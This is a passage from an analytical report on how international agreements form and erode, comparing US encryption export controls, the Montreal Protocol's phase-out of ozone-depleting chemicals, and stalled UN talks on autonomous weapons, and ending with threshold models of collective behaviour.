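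But the experience of the council's own committee suggests that consultation would not have saved the policy. Its members came from government, business and science, and most could see the secret evidence. After deliberating for 18 months, they reached a consensus that the controls should be relaxed.

The order of events also suggests that commercial demand was the main cause. Companies began to fight the controls once their customers needed encryption, and Inman himself attributes the end of voluntary review to the growing uses of encryption. Agreement broke down largely because compliance had become expensive. The earlier agreement had involved a small group of academics who gave up very little, so it could hardly have bound an entire industry twenty years later.

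The ease of copying software, which also makes downloadable AI models hard to control, only partly explains why the export controls on encryption failed. Zimmermann's program embarrassed the government, but the rules still held back the large companies whose products most people used. Those companies obeyed the rules while lobbying Congress to change them. Copying mainly strengthened their argument, because they could point out that a determined foreign buyer would get strong encryption anyway.

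After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

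## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The ozone layer is a part of the atmosphere, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where ozone gas absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. From the 1930s, companies made *chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs) for refrigerators, and later for spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning electronics. CFCs are mostly non-toxic and don't burn. They hardly break down near the ground, so they last long enough to reach the ozone layer and damage it. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, says member governments have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

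The ozone limits gained support even as governments made them much stricter, whereas American encryption controls lost support as they became more expensive to obey. The main governments and producers were still arguing about whether to cut CFCs when the talks began, so most of the agreement on this norm developed during and after the negotiations.

### The dispute before Montreal

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere would split CFC molecules and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same.

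By the mid-1980s the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted international cuts in CFCs. The European Community exported about a third of the CFCs it made and preferred a cap on production capacity. European factories had spare capacity, so output could have kept growing under the cap. Britain and France defended their producers, while West Germany moved towards accepting cuts. American officials were also divided, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. A convention signed in Vienna in March 1985 committed governments to research but not to cuts.

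Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one part of Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. This *ozone hole* alarmed the public, but nobody had yet established its cause, and the negotiators officially left it out of their discussions. American producers worried that Congress would regulate them but not their European rivals. In September 1986 their main lobby group accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production.

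The strongest evidence came just as governments were signing the treaty. In August and September 1987, measurements from research aircraft flown into the ozone hole showed that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, still wrote to senators in early March 1988 that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had known the terms of the treaty for six months, so the new evidence is the most likely reason it changed its position.

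### How a promise to halve CFCs became a ban

Twenty-four governments and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the 1990s. American scientists had calculated that a cut of about 85 per cent was needed just to stop chlorine from building up further. But the European Community would not have accepted such a cut, and the negotiators expected to revisit the agreed target.

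The Montreal Protocol allows its members to tighten its limits over time. Panels of experts review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Many of the engineers on the technology panel work for companies that use the chemicals, so they know which replacements work. Members can then use an *adjustment* to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every member after six months, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

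Richer members agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. No single parliament could have delayed either change, whereas any one of nine governments can still keep the nuclear test ban from taking effect.

Developing countries had used few CFCs and done little of the damage, so the treaty gave them ten more years to comply. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that Rwanda phased out CFCs in 2010 and plans to give up HCFCs, a milder group of ozone-depleting substitutes, by 2030. China and India, which both expected to make many more refrigerators, wanted more than a delay and had not signed. In 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. China joined the treaty the next year and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered more to their governments than concern about ozone, though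 they may have come to share that concern.

Members also used both help and pressure when a country fell behind. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied foreign aid to a timetable. Donors paid to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in December 2000.

### Why joining paid once others had joined

A country that stays out of an environmental treaty normally saves the cost of compliance and still gets most of the benefit. The Montreal Protocol reduced this advantage by restricting trade. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later rules also stopped members from exporting CFCs to non-members and from buying products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

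Suppose a country sells refrigerators to nine others and earns $10 million a year from each. Replacing CFCs would cost it $35 million a year. If it joins, it can sell CFC-free refrigerators to all nine and keeps $90 million minus $35 million, or $55 million. If it stays out and goes on using CFCs, it loses every market that has joined:

| Trading partners in the treaty | Earnings if it joins | Earnings if it stays out |
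|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55 million | $90 million |
| 3 | $55 million | $60 million |
| 4 | $55 million | $50 million |
| 8 | $55 million | $10 million |

Each new member makes staying out less valuable, and once the fourth partner joins, the country does better by joining too. Without the trade limits, staying out would always be worth $90 million. The example leaves out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer because a small country would get nearly all of that benefit whether or not it joined.

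The economist Scott Barrett has made this argument about the Montreal Protocol itself. The treaty's trade limits produce a tipping point like the one Finnemore and Sikkink describe, but governments can join without caring about the norm or their reputations. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, joined in 1992, probably in large part to protect those sales. The first members needed other reasons to join. To reduce their risk, the negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect only once at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. The trade limits therefore applied to a large market from the start.

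The Montreal Protocol eventually gained 198 parties, which left almost no one to penalise for staying out. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* calls it one of the rare treaties to achieve universal ratification. It is difficult to know how many governments joined because they believed in the norm and how many joined to avoid the penalties.

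### The mystery of CFC-11

Foam makers used CFC-11 to create the bubbles in insulation. Production for such uses should have ended everywhere by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but as the leaks decline, its concentration in the air should fall a little faster each year. Sunlight destroys the gas slowly and at a roughly known rate, so scientists can work out total emissions from the concentration. If the concentration falls more slowly than expected, someone must be releasing more.

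In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that average emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012. A growing difference in concentration between the hemispheres suggested a northern source, and other pollutants reaching Hawaii in the same air suggested eastern Asia. Faster leaks from old foam could not easily explain such a large rise, so Montzka's team suspected unreported new production.

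A year later a team led by Matt Rigby and Sunyoung Park located much of the source using measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind brought polluted air. The team used weather models to trace that air back, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best explain the spikes. Eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Other regions had too few stations nearby for anyone to trace the rest.

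The *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The treaty's members discussed the findings in Quito in November 2018 and asked for more research, but did not formally find China in breach. Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand companies, shut down illegal production and promised better monitoring. However, the amounts they reported finding were far too small to explain the scientists' figures.

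Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and his colleagues later put the 2019 total at 52,000 tonnes, about 18,000 less than in 2018 and close to the average for 2008–2012. According to Axios' *UN report* (2023), the scientists concluded that the decline had put the ozone layer back on course.

China's response suggests that the norm was strong, since its government treated the production as a crime and nobody argued that it should be legal. But the norm was easy to enforce in this case, because the violators were small private companies with little political power and foreign scientists had made their emissions embarrassing. The Soviet and Syrian governments were hiding their own weapons programmes, which they had far more reason to protect. Scientists in neighbouring countries could also detect the CFC-11 without China's permission to inspect factories.

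Detection still took about five years and depended on the wind. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026, members meeting in Kigali discussed new stations, particularly in the global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on how host countries would operate them. A similar source in much of the world might therefore still go unnoticed.

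### Were there already substitutes?

A sceptic could say that the treaty succeeded because it required so little. Companies had substitutes and expected to profit from them. The patents on CFCs had expired long ago and CFC profits were low. Only firms with large research departments could develop the next generation of refrigerants. On this view, DuPont had less to lose from a ban than its competitors did, and governments merely agreed to what industry already wanted.

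By 1987, American spray can manufacturers had been using other propellants or simple pumps for almost ten years. The most promising substitute for refrigerators was HFC-134a, a known compound that contains no chlorine. But no company was producing it commercially, toxicity tests would take years, and it did not mix with the oils in existing compressors. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market. The first commercial plants opened at the end of 1990, after governments had created that market.

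Electronics companies, which cleaned circuit boards with another CFC, were even less prepared and saw no general replacement in 1987. In January 1988 AT&T and a small firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made partly from citrus peel, and other manufacturers later found ways to avoid cleaning the boards. Such alternatives took business away from chemical companies, so the expected profits were less certain than the sceptic suggests. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, which made them easier to give up but also gave the company only a weak reason to plan a worldwide ban.

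Government interests explain support for the protocol better than company profits do. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the estimated benefits would have been more than sixty times the cost. These estimates depend heavily on the value placed on a life and on long-range forecasts. Still, a government that believed them had strong reason to support the protocol even without a norm.

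The prospect of substitutes surely made the first agreement easier to reach, and cheap substitutes later helped countries keep to it. But in 1987 governments set deadlines for refrigerators and electronics before industry knew how to meet them.

### Compliance and recovery in 2026

HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties added them to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. According to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc*, 174 of the 198 parties have accepted the amendment. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that global HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

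Those figures come from governments' own reports. Here too, measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that escapes mainly when factories make another refrigerant, remain well above the reported total. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* says this raises doubts about compliance. In Kigali, members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for more analysis, but failed to agree on better licensing, reporting and measures against illegal trade.

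They also agreed to shrink the fund to $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money. It had $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026) reports that the treaty's experts had estimated that $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion was needed. According to EIA, American delegates had complained in 2025 that the previous amount was too high. If developing countries joined partly for the money, a smaller fund could test their commitment.

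The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of compliance, because very cold air over Antarctica makes ozone break down faster. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. NASA's Paul Newman, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

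According to the WMO, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full version of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due at the end of the year, may revise these dates.

A legal exemption could delay the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals used as *feedstocks*, the raw materials for other chemicals, because its drafters thought that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. Feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At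 current rates, these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by six to eleven years, to about 2073. That date is much later than the WMO's 2040, apparently because it is based on the chemicals in the air, while the WMO's is based on ozone itself. Members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not reach agreement (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

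## Talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that supporters of the mine ban gave up on in 1996. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, with no fallback like that of the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote when they can't all agree. In November 2026 most of the convention's parties wanted to start negotiating binding rules but failed to get a mandate.

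Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, describes them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A person may still have set the parameters of the target beforehand. The operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explains. A drone whose pilot picks the target is not autonomous under this definition. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. Warships have for decades carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and few people want to ban those. Much of the argument is about which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate.

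### From a human rights report to a draft text

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council, asked governments to halt the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the report led to the arms control talks in Geneva. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that year to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal group of government experts, which had to decide by consensus.

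The same few governments resisted a treaty from early on. Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* reports that in 2018 campaigners named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents and counted 26 countries in favour of a total ban. Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica* lists Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for new rules at the convention's 2021 review conference. ICRC (2021) called the result a missed opportunity, but found that a majority of states were ready to give up the most dangerous of these weapons and limit the others.

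In 2023 the parties gave the experts a narrower task, to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Meanwhile, support for going further grew. At the group's September 2025 session, 42 states made a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) treats as a highlight of the week. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

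### What the experts agreed and what they left out

American and Russian opposition still made agreement doubtful on 4 September 2026, the last day of the experts' final session, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The experts adopted a report by consensus that night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the report a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

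In den Bosch summarised the report to the parties a few days later. An unofficial transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts had agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. They had also agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons, that complying with those laws requires control and human judgment, and that people remain accountable for what the weapons do. The report lists some measures for reducing risks such as biased target selection.

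Several governments regretted what the experts had removed. Brazil and Ireland regretted the loss of the requirements that such weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace how they were used. Norway had wanted a person to authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. The Red Cross had wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

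The consensus rule can shorten a text, as one deletion by the chair shows. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations would not accept a paragraph containing the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing duties under the laws of war, so the chair removed the whole paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations.

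The parties found agreement easier because the text was not binding. Portugal's delegate made this point at the same session, arguing that they could be more flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty. The text also allowed different interpretations. Russia, for example, agrees that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes, which would mean that a state seldom had to admit giving up control.

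### The conference of November 2026

The parties' Seventh Review Conference began on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of the year, and the campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate one.

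The consensus requirement also applied to procedure, and the conference lost much of its week to procedural disputes. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of countries that are not parties. The parties never reviewed their existing rules, although the conference is named for that review.

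The talks finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The group of experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The word "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", which some delegations had objected to, according to the president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates "elaborate" as "develop".

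The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, since the experts are now supposed to produce the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to A News. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

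### Who blocked a binding mandate

Journalists agree that Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed binding rules, but divide the blame differently. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) holds the three jointly responsible for the deadlock. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, attributes the weak outcome mainly to Russia. Antena 3 goes furthest, relaying the account of diplomats who told *The Guardian* that the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, whereas the Americans had hesitated over a binding treaty but looked for words that everyone could accept. The Red Cross, which needs access to all sides in a war, did not name any country.

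These accounts are compatible if delaying the conference is treated separately from opposing a treaty. Russia probably did most of the obstructing, but its objections meant that the United States and Israel never had to show whether they would have blocked a binding mandate by themselves. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and expected these weapons to have large advantages. The American delegate was more accommodating and asked for several years of detailed work on how existing law applies. Israel stressed that the experts' report did not prejudge the outcome.

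China's position is harder to read. In September its delegate asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. In 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. It defined these weapons so narrowly that one a person could still switch off would not count, and a protocol on those terms would restrict China very little.

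Reports also conflict on where the European states stand. Antena 3 says they were open to a protocol, then names Britain, France and Germany among those that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. France had said in September that it could support a mandate to negotiate but would settle for whatever could win consensus. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be binding. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support. All three might well accept a protocol that the United States accepted, but none of them seems willing to push hard for one.

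### How 163 votes and a blocked decision fit together

A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The Red Cross describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The committee decides by majority, and its resolutions are not binding. Its first resolution on the subject, in 2023, received 164 votes but mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The new resolution makes a much stronger demand and has about the same level of support.

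The Assembly and the convention also have different members. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states are not parties to it. A government can vote for talks on an "instrument" without wanting a treaty. Reuters counted around 100 countries in favour of binding rules, and according to Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 expressed support for them during the conference.

Under the convention's rule, 127 governments could agree on a text and still fail to adopt it, so the blocked mandate doesn't show how many states support a treaty. The positions of the states that matter most are clearer, because several of the main producers have said openly that they do not want new binding limits. Supporters of a treaty passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states some time ago, but the critical states, here the largest military powers, have not joined them.

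The one real advantage of the consensus rule is that it shows what Russia, the United States, China and Israel will all accept. They have agreed to a text saying that the use of autonomous weapons requires control and human judgment. A majority vote would have produced stronger language, but it would not have shown that these four governments accept that requirement.

### The blinding-laser ban and the 2003 protocol

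The same forum has banned a weapon by consensus before. In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, the parties prohibited the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for this since the late 1980s. A Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale. The United States had been developing its own laser weapons and resisted a ban until the Pentagon changed its policy that September. Armies have not used blinding lasers on any scale since, and campaigners often cite the ban as proof that governments can outlaw a weapon before it spreads.

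Most armies gave up little under the protocol on blinding lasers, because they already had bullets and shells to use against enemy soldiers. They kept the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not punish a soldier whose rangefinder blinds someone by accident. American officers also had reason to fear that enemies would one day use cheap blinding lasers on U.S. troops. At the same conference, the parties failed to agree on stricter rules for landmines, which armies had laid in the millions.

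The consensus rule was the same for blinding lasers and mines, so it can't explain why the negotiation on lasers succeeded and the one on mines failed. The difference was that armies wanted to keep mines more than blinding lasers, and in that respect autonomous weapons are closer to mines. Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than blinding lasers, which have a distinct purpose, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any drone.

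The parties to the convention adopted a binding protocol on explosive remnants of war in November 2003. It requires whoever controls an area after a war to clear unexploded shells and bombs there, and requires the armies that fired them to share records and help. Antena 3 repeats a claim that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, but this is true only of rules about which weapons armies may use and how, the last of which were the mine rules of May 1996.

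The 2003 protocol is also a hopeful precedent for the talks that begin in 2027. Its mandate called for an "instrument" without specifying that it would be binding, and the negotiators finished a binding protocol within about a year. In September Norway cited that mandate as a model for bringing technical experts into the talks. But the negotiators in 2003 did have permission to negotiate, and the military powers could accept the protocol without giving up any weapons.

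### A treaty with or without the main producers

If the talks fail in 2028, supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did over mines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations. Singapore argued at the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. India, South Korea and South Africa also warned against moving the talks, although South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate. Russia, which would lose its veto in other forums, called them counterproductive.

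The mine ban weakens Singapore's argument, because some countries that never joined still used fewer mines. But the stigma against mines depended on outsiders being able to recognise a mine. A drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one whose pilot chose the target, so an army accused of an autonomous attack can say that a person approved it. The experts' traceability requirement, which was deleted, would have made that claim easier to check. A treaty written outside the convention could restore the requirement, but only the treaty's members would have to keep the records.

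Mid-sized arms producers may matter more to a treaty than the total number of members, as Britain and France probably did to the mine ban. Antena 3 names both among the countries now developing AI weapons, along with Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. If most of these six joined, a treaty could limit what many armies buy even without Russia and the United States. Without any of them, it would mostly bind countries that had no means of developing such weapons.

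The military powers could also cite a weak text as proof that the matter was settled, as opponents of the weaker cluster munitions agreement feared in 2011. For now, supporters lose little by working within the convention until 2028, provided they prepare a draft they could take elsewhere. American and European officials might be more flexible if they faced the prospect of a treaty written without them. That prospect would probably have less effect on Russia, which stayed out of the mine ban and kept laying mines.

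### What armies are doing in the meantime

Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already have "last-mile" autonomy. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) describes how a pilot flies the drone towards a target and software takes over for the final approach. This is useful because jamming often cuts the radio link near the front, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is much more likely to hit.

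It is less clear how far fully autonomous attacks have spread. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, said after the conference that killer robots "are already here". Other activists told the Associated Press that armies had in some instances used drones able to strike independently, but the agency reported that widespread use had not begun. A News points out that public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a given attack.

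Armies also use AI to draw up lists of targets, as Israel did in Gaza. Such a system falls outside the experts' definition if an officer approves each strike, even if the officer spends very little time on the decision. Antena 3 reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. Planners may have studied many of these targets for months, but at that pace it is unclear how much judgment each approval involved.

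Cordula Droege, a senior legal official at the Red Cross, told *The Guardian* that it would be much harder to put "the genie back in the bottle" if governments left these weapons unregulated. She thinks machines should never be allowed to target people, but she does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Accepting that rule would be a much larger concession now than in 2013, because soldiers are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine. Armies that have trained with such weapons and companies that sell them will argue for keeping them.

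So far, wartime use has discouraged a new prohibition more than it has discredited the general idea of human control. The American government said during the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at their meeting that week. But the practical limits of that idea are easy to move. A drone that keeps following the vehicle its pilot chose has not selected a target, but it does select one if that vehicle disappears and its software looks for another. An army can add this ability with a software update.

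## How consensus is built, kept and lost

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have followed much of the plan that worked against landmines. They formed a coalition, recruited friendly governments and helped to win a large majority at the United Nations, yet several of the main producers still refuse a treaty. Much of the difference between the two campaigns' results is outside the campaigners' control, because it depends on how much armies value the weapon and how many governments will accept a treaty before their rivals do.

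### How agreement starts

Norm entrepreneurs often begin by changing how an issue is framed. The campaign against landmines drew attention from the mines' military use to the people who stepped on them. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes later campaigns that did the same. Supporters of an arms trade treaty gave the UN Secretary-General a petition made up of a million faces. Supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shifted discussion from deterrence to what a nuclear explosion does to a city. The treaty passed, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it, so a new framing can win votes without persuading the governments that own the weapons. Focusing on victims is also harder with cyberattacks, because people affected by a hospital's closure may never know that an attack caused it.

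Experts can influence governments that campaigners cannot reach. Haas (1992) defines an *epistemic community*, or expert community, as a group of professionals with recognised knowledge of a field who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Agreeing on the science is not enough. Physicists who agree on how a bomb works but disagree about whether anyone should build it are not an epistemic community.

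Governments turn to these groups when they cannot work out the consequences of their own choices. In the 1980s few ministers could explain how the chemicals in spray cans affected ozone 20 kilometres up, so the chemists who could explain it also helped governments to see what their interests were. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) makes a similar argument about nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders depended on American specialists' theories about how one might start.

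Expert agreement doesn't guarantee influence. Haas accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and cites a study of post-war economic planning in which they prevailed only on matters far from political argument. The American committee on encryption reached a consensus in 1996, but the government kept most of its controls until Congress was close to loosening them. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later researchers focused narrowly on groups of scientists, one case at a time. Such studies can show how experts succeeded, but they aren't a reliable way to judge how often governments ignore expert advice.

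A shock can produce in weeks the consensus that experts have failed to build in years. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, credit the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 with international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 with new rules for banks. In their view, a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes. They add that crises often produce some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance, and that the response works best when institutions and monitoring already exist. The ozone hole fits this last point well, because governments had signed a framework treaty two months before they learned of the hole. After the gassing of Halabja, by contrast, negotiators needed four more years to finish a ban on chemical weapons.

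Project Ploughshares finds that most weapons bans came only after governments had seen the weapons' harm in war, with blinding lasers as the main exception. But war can also weaken a ban, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded five governments to leave the mine ban treaty.

Many strict agreements began as narrow ones. All six treaties that Project Ploughshares examines had a weaker predecessor. The Geneva Protocol, for example, preceded the chemical and biological weapons conventions. But all six treaties succeeded, so the sample leaves out weak agreements that never led to stronger ones. A narrow agreement can even reduce the pressure for a wider one. The 1963 test ban dealt with the fallout that had alarmed the public, and 33 years passed before governments signed a ban on underground tests. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol much faster, probably because it included a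 procedure for doing so.

### A threshold model with ten states

Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody could predict when a norm would tip. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already given a good reason. He studied choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, whose advantages and disadvantages depend on what others do. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people, but the same reasoning applies to ten states considering a treaty.

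Suppose ten states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 joins without waiting for anyone. That gives the treaty one member, which is enough for the state with threshold 1. Two members are enough for the state with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined.

If one state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The state with threshold 0 still joins, but every other state wants to see at least two members first, so the treaty stops at one member. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

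The two groups of governments are almost identical, but a journalist comparing the two treaties would probably write that the world supported one and rejected the other. Granovetter warns against this kind of inference, including the assumption that people who act alike must share a norm. In the group where all ten states joined, nine did so only because others had. A treaty can therefore have near-universal membership, as the Montreal Protocol does, even when few governments are convinced.

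The result depends on how spread out the thresholds are as well as on their average. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people riot if the thresholds are bunched fairly closely, but almost everyone does once their standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes roughly 12.2. Diplomats can rarely measure governments' thresholds, let alone this precisely.

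Some states also have more influence than others. Granovetter allows for this by giving a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. Suppose that, in the treaty that stopped at one member, one of the two states with threshold 2 counts the first member, a powerful ally, as two. It then joins, which brings the membership to two, so the other state with threshold 2 joins as well, and the rest follow. This could help explain why Britain and France may have mattered so much to the mine ban.

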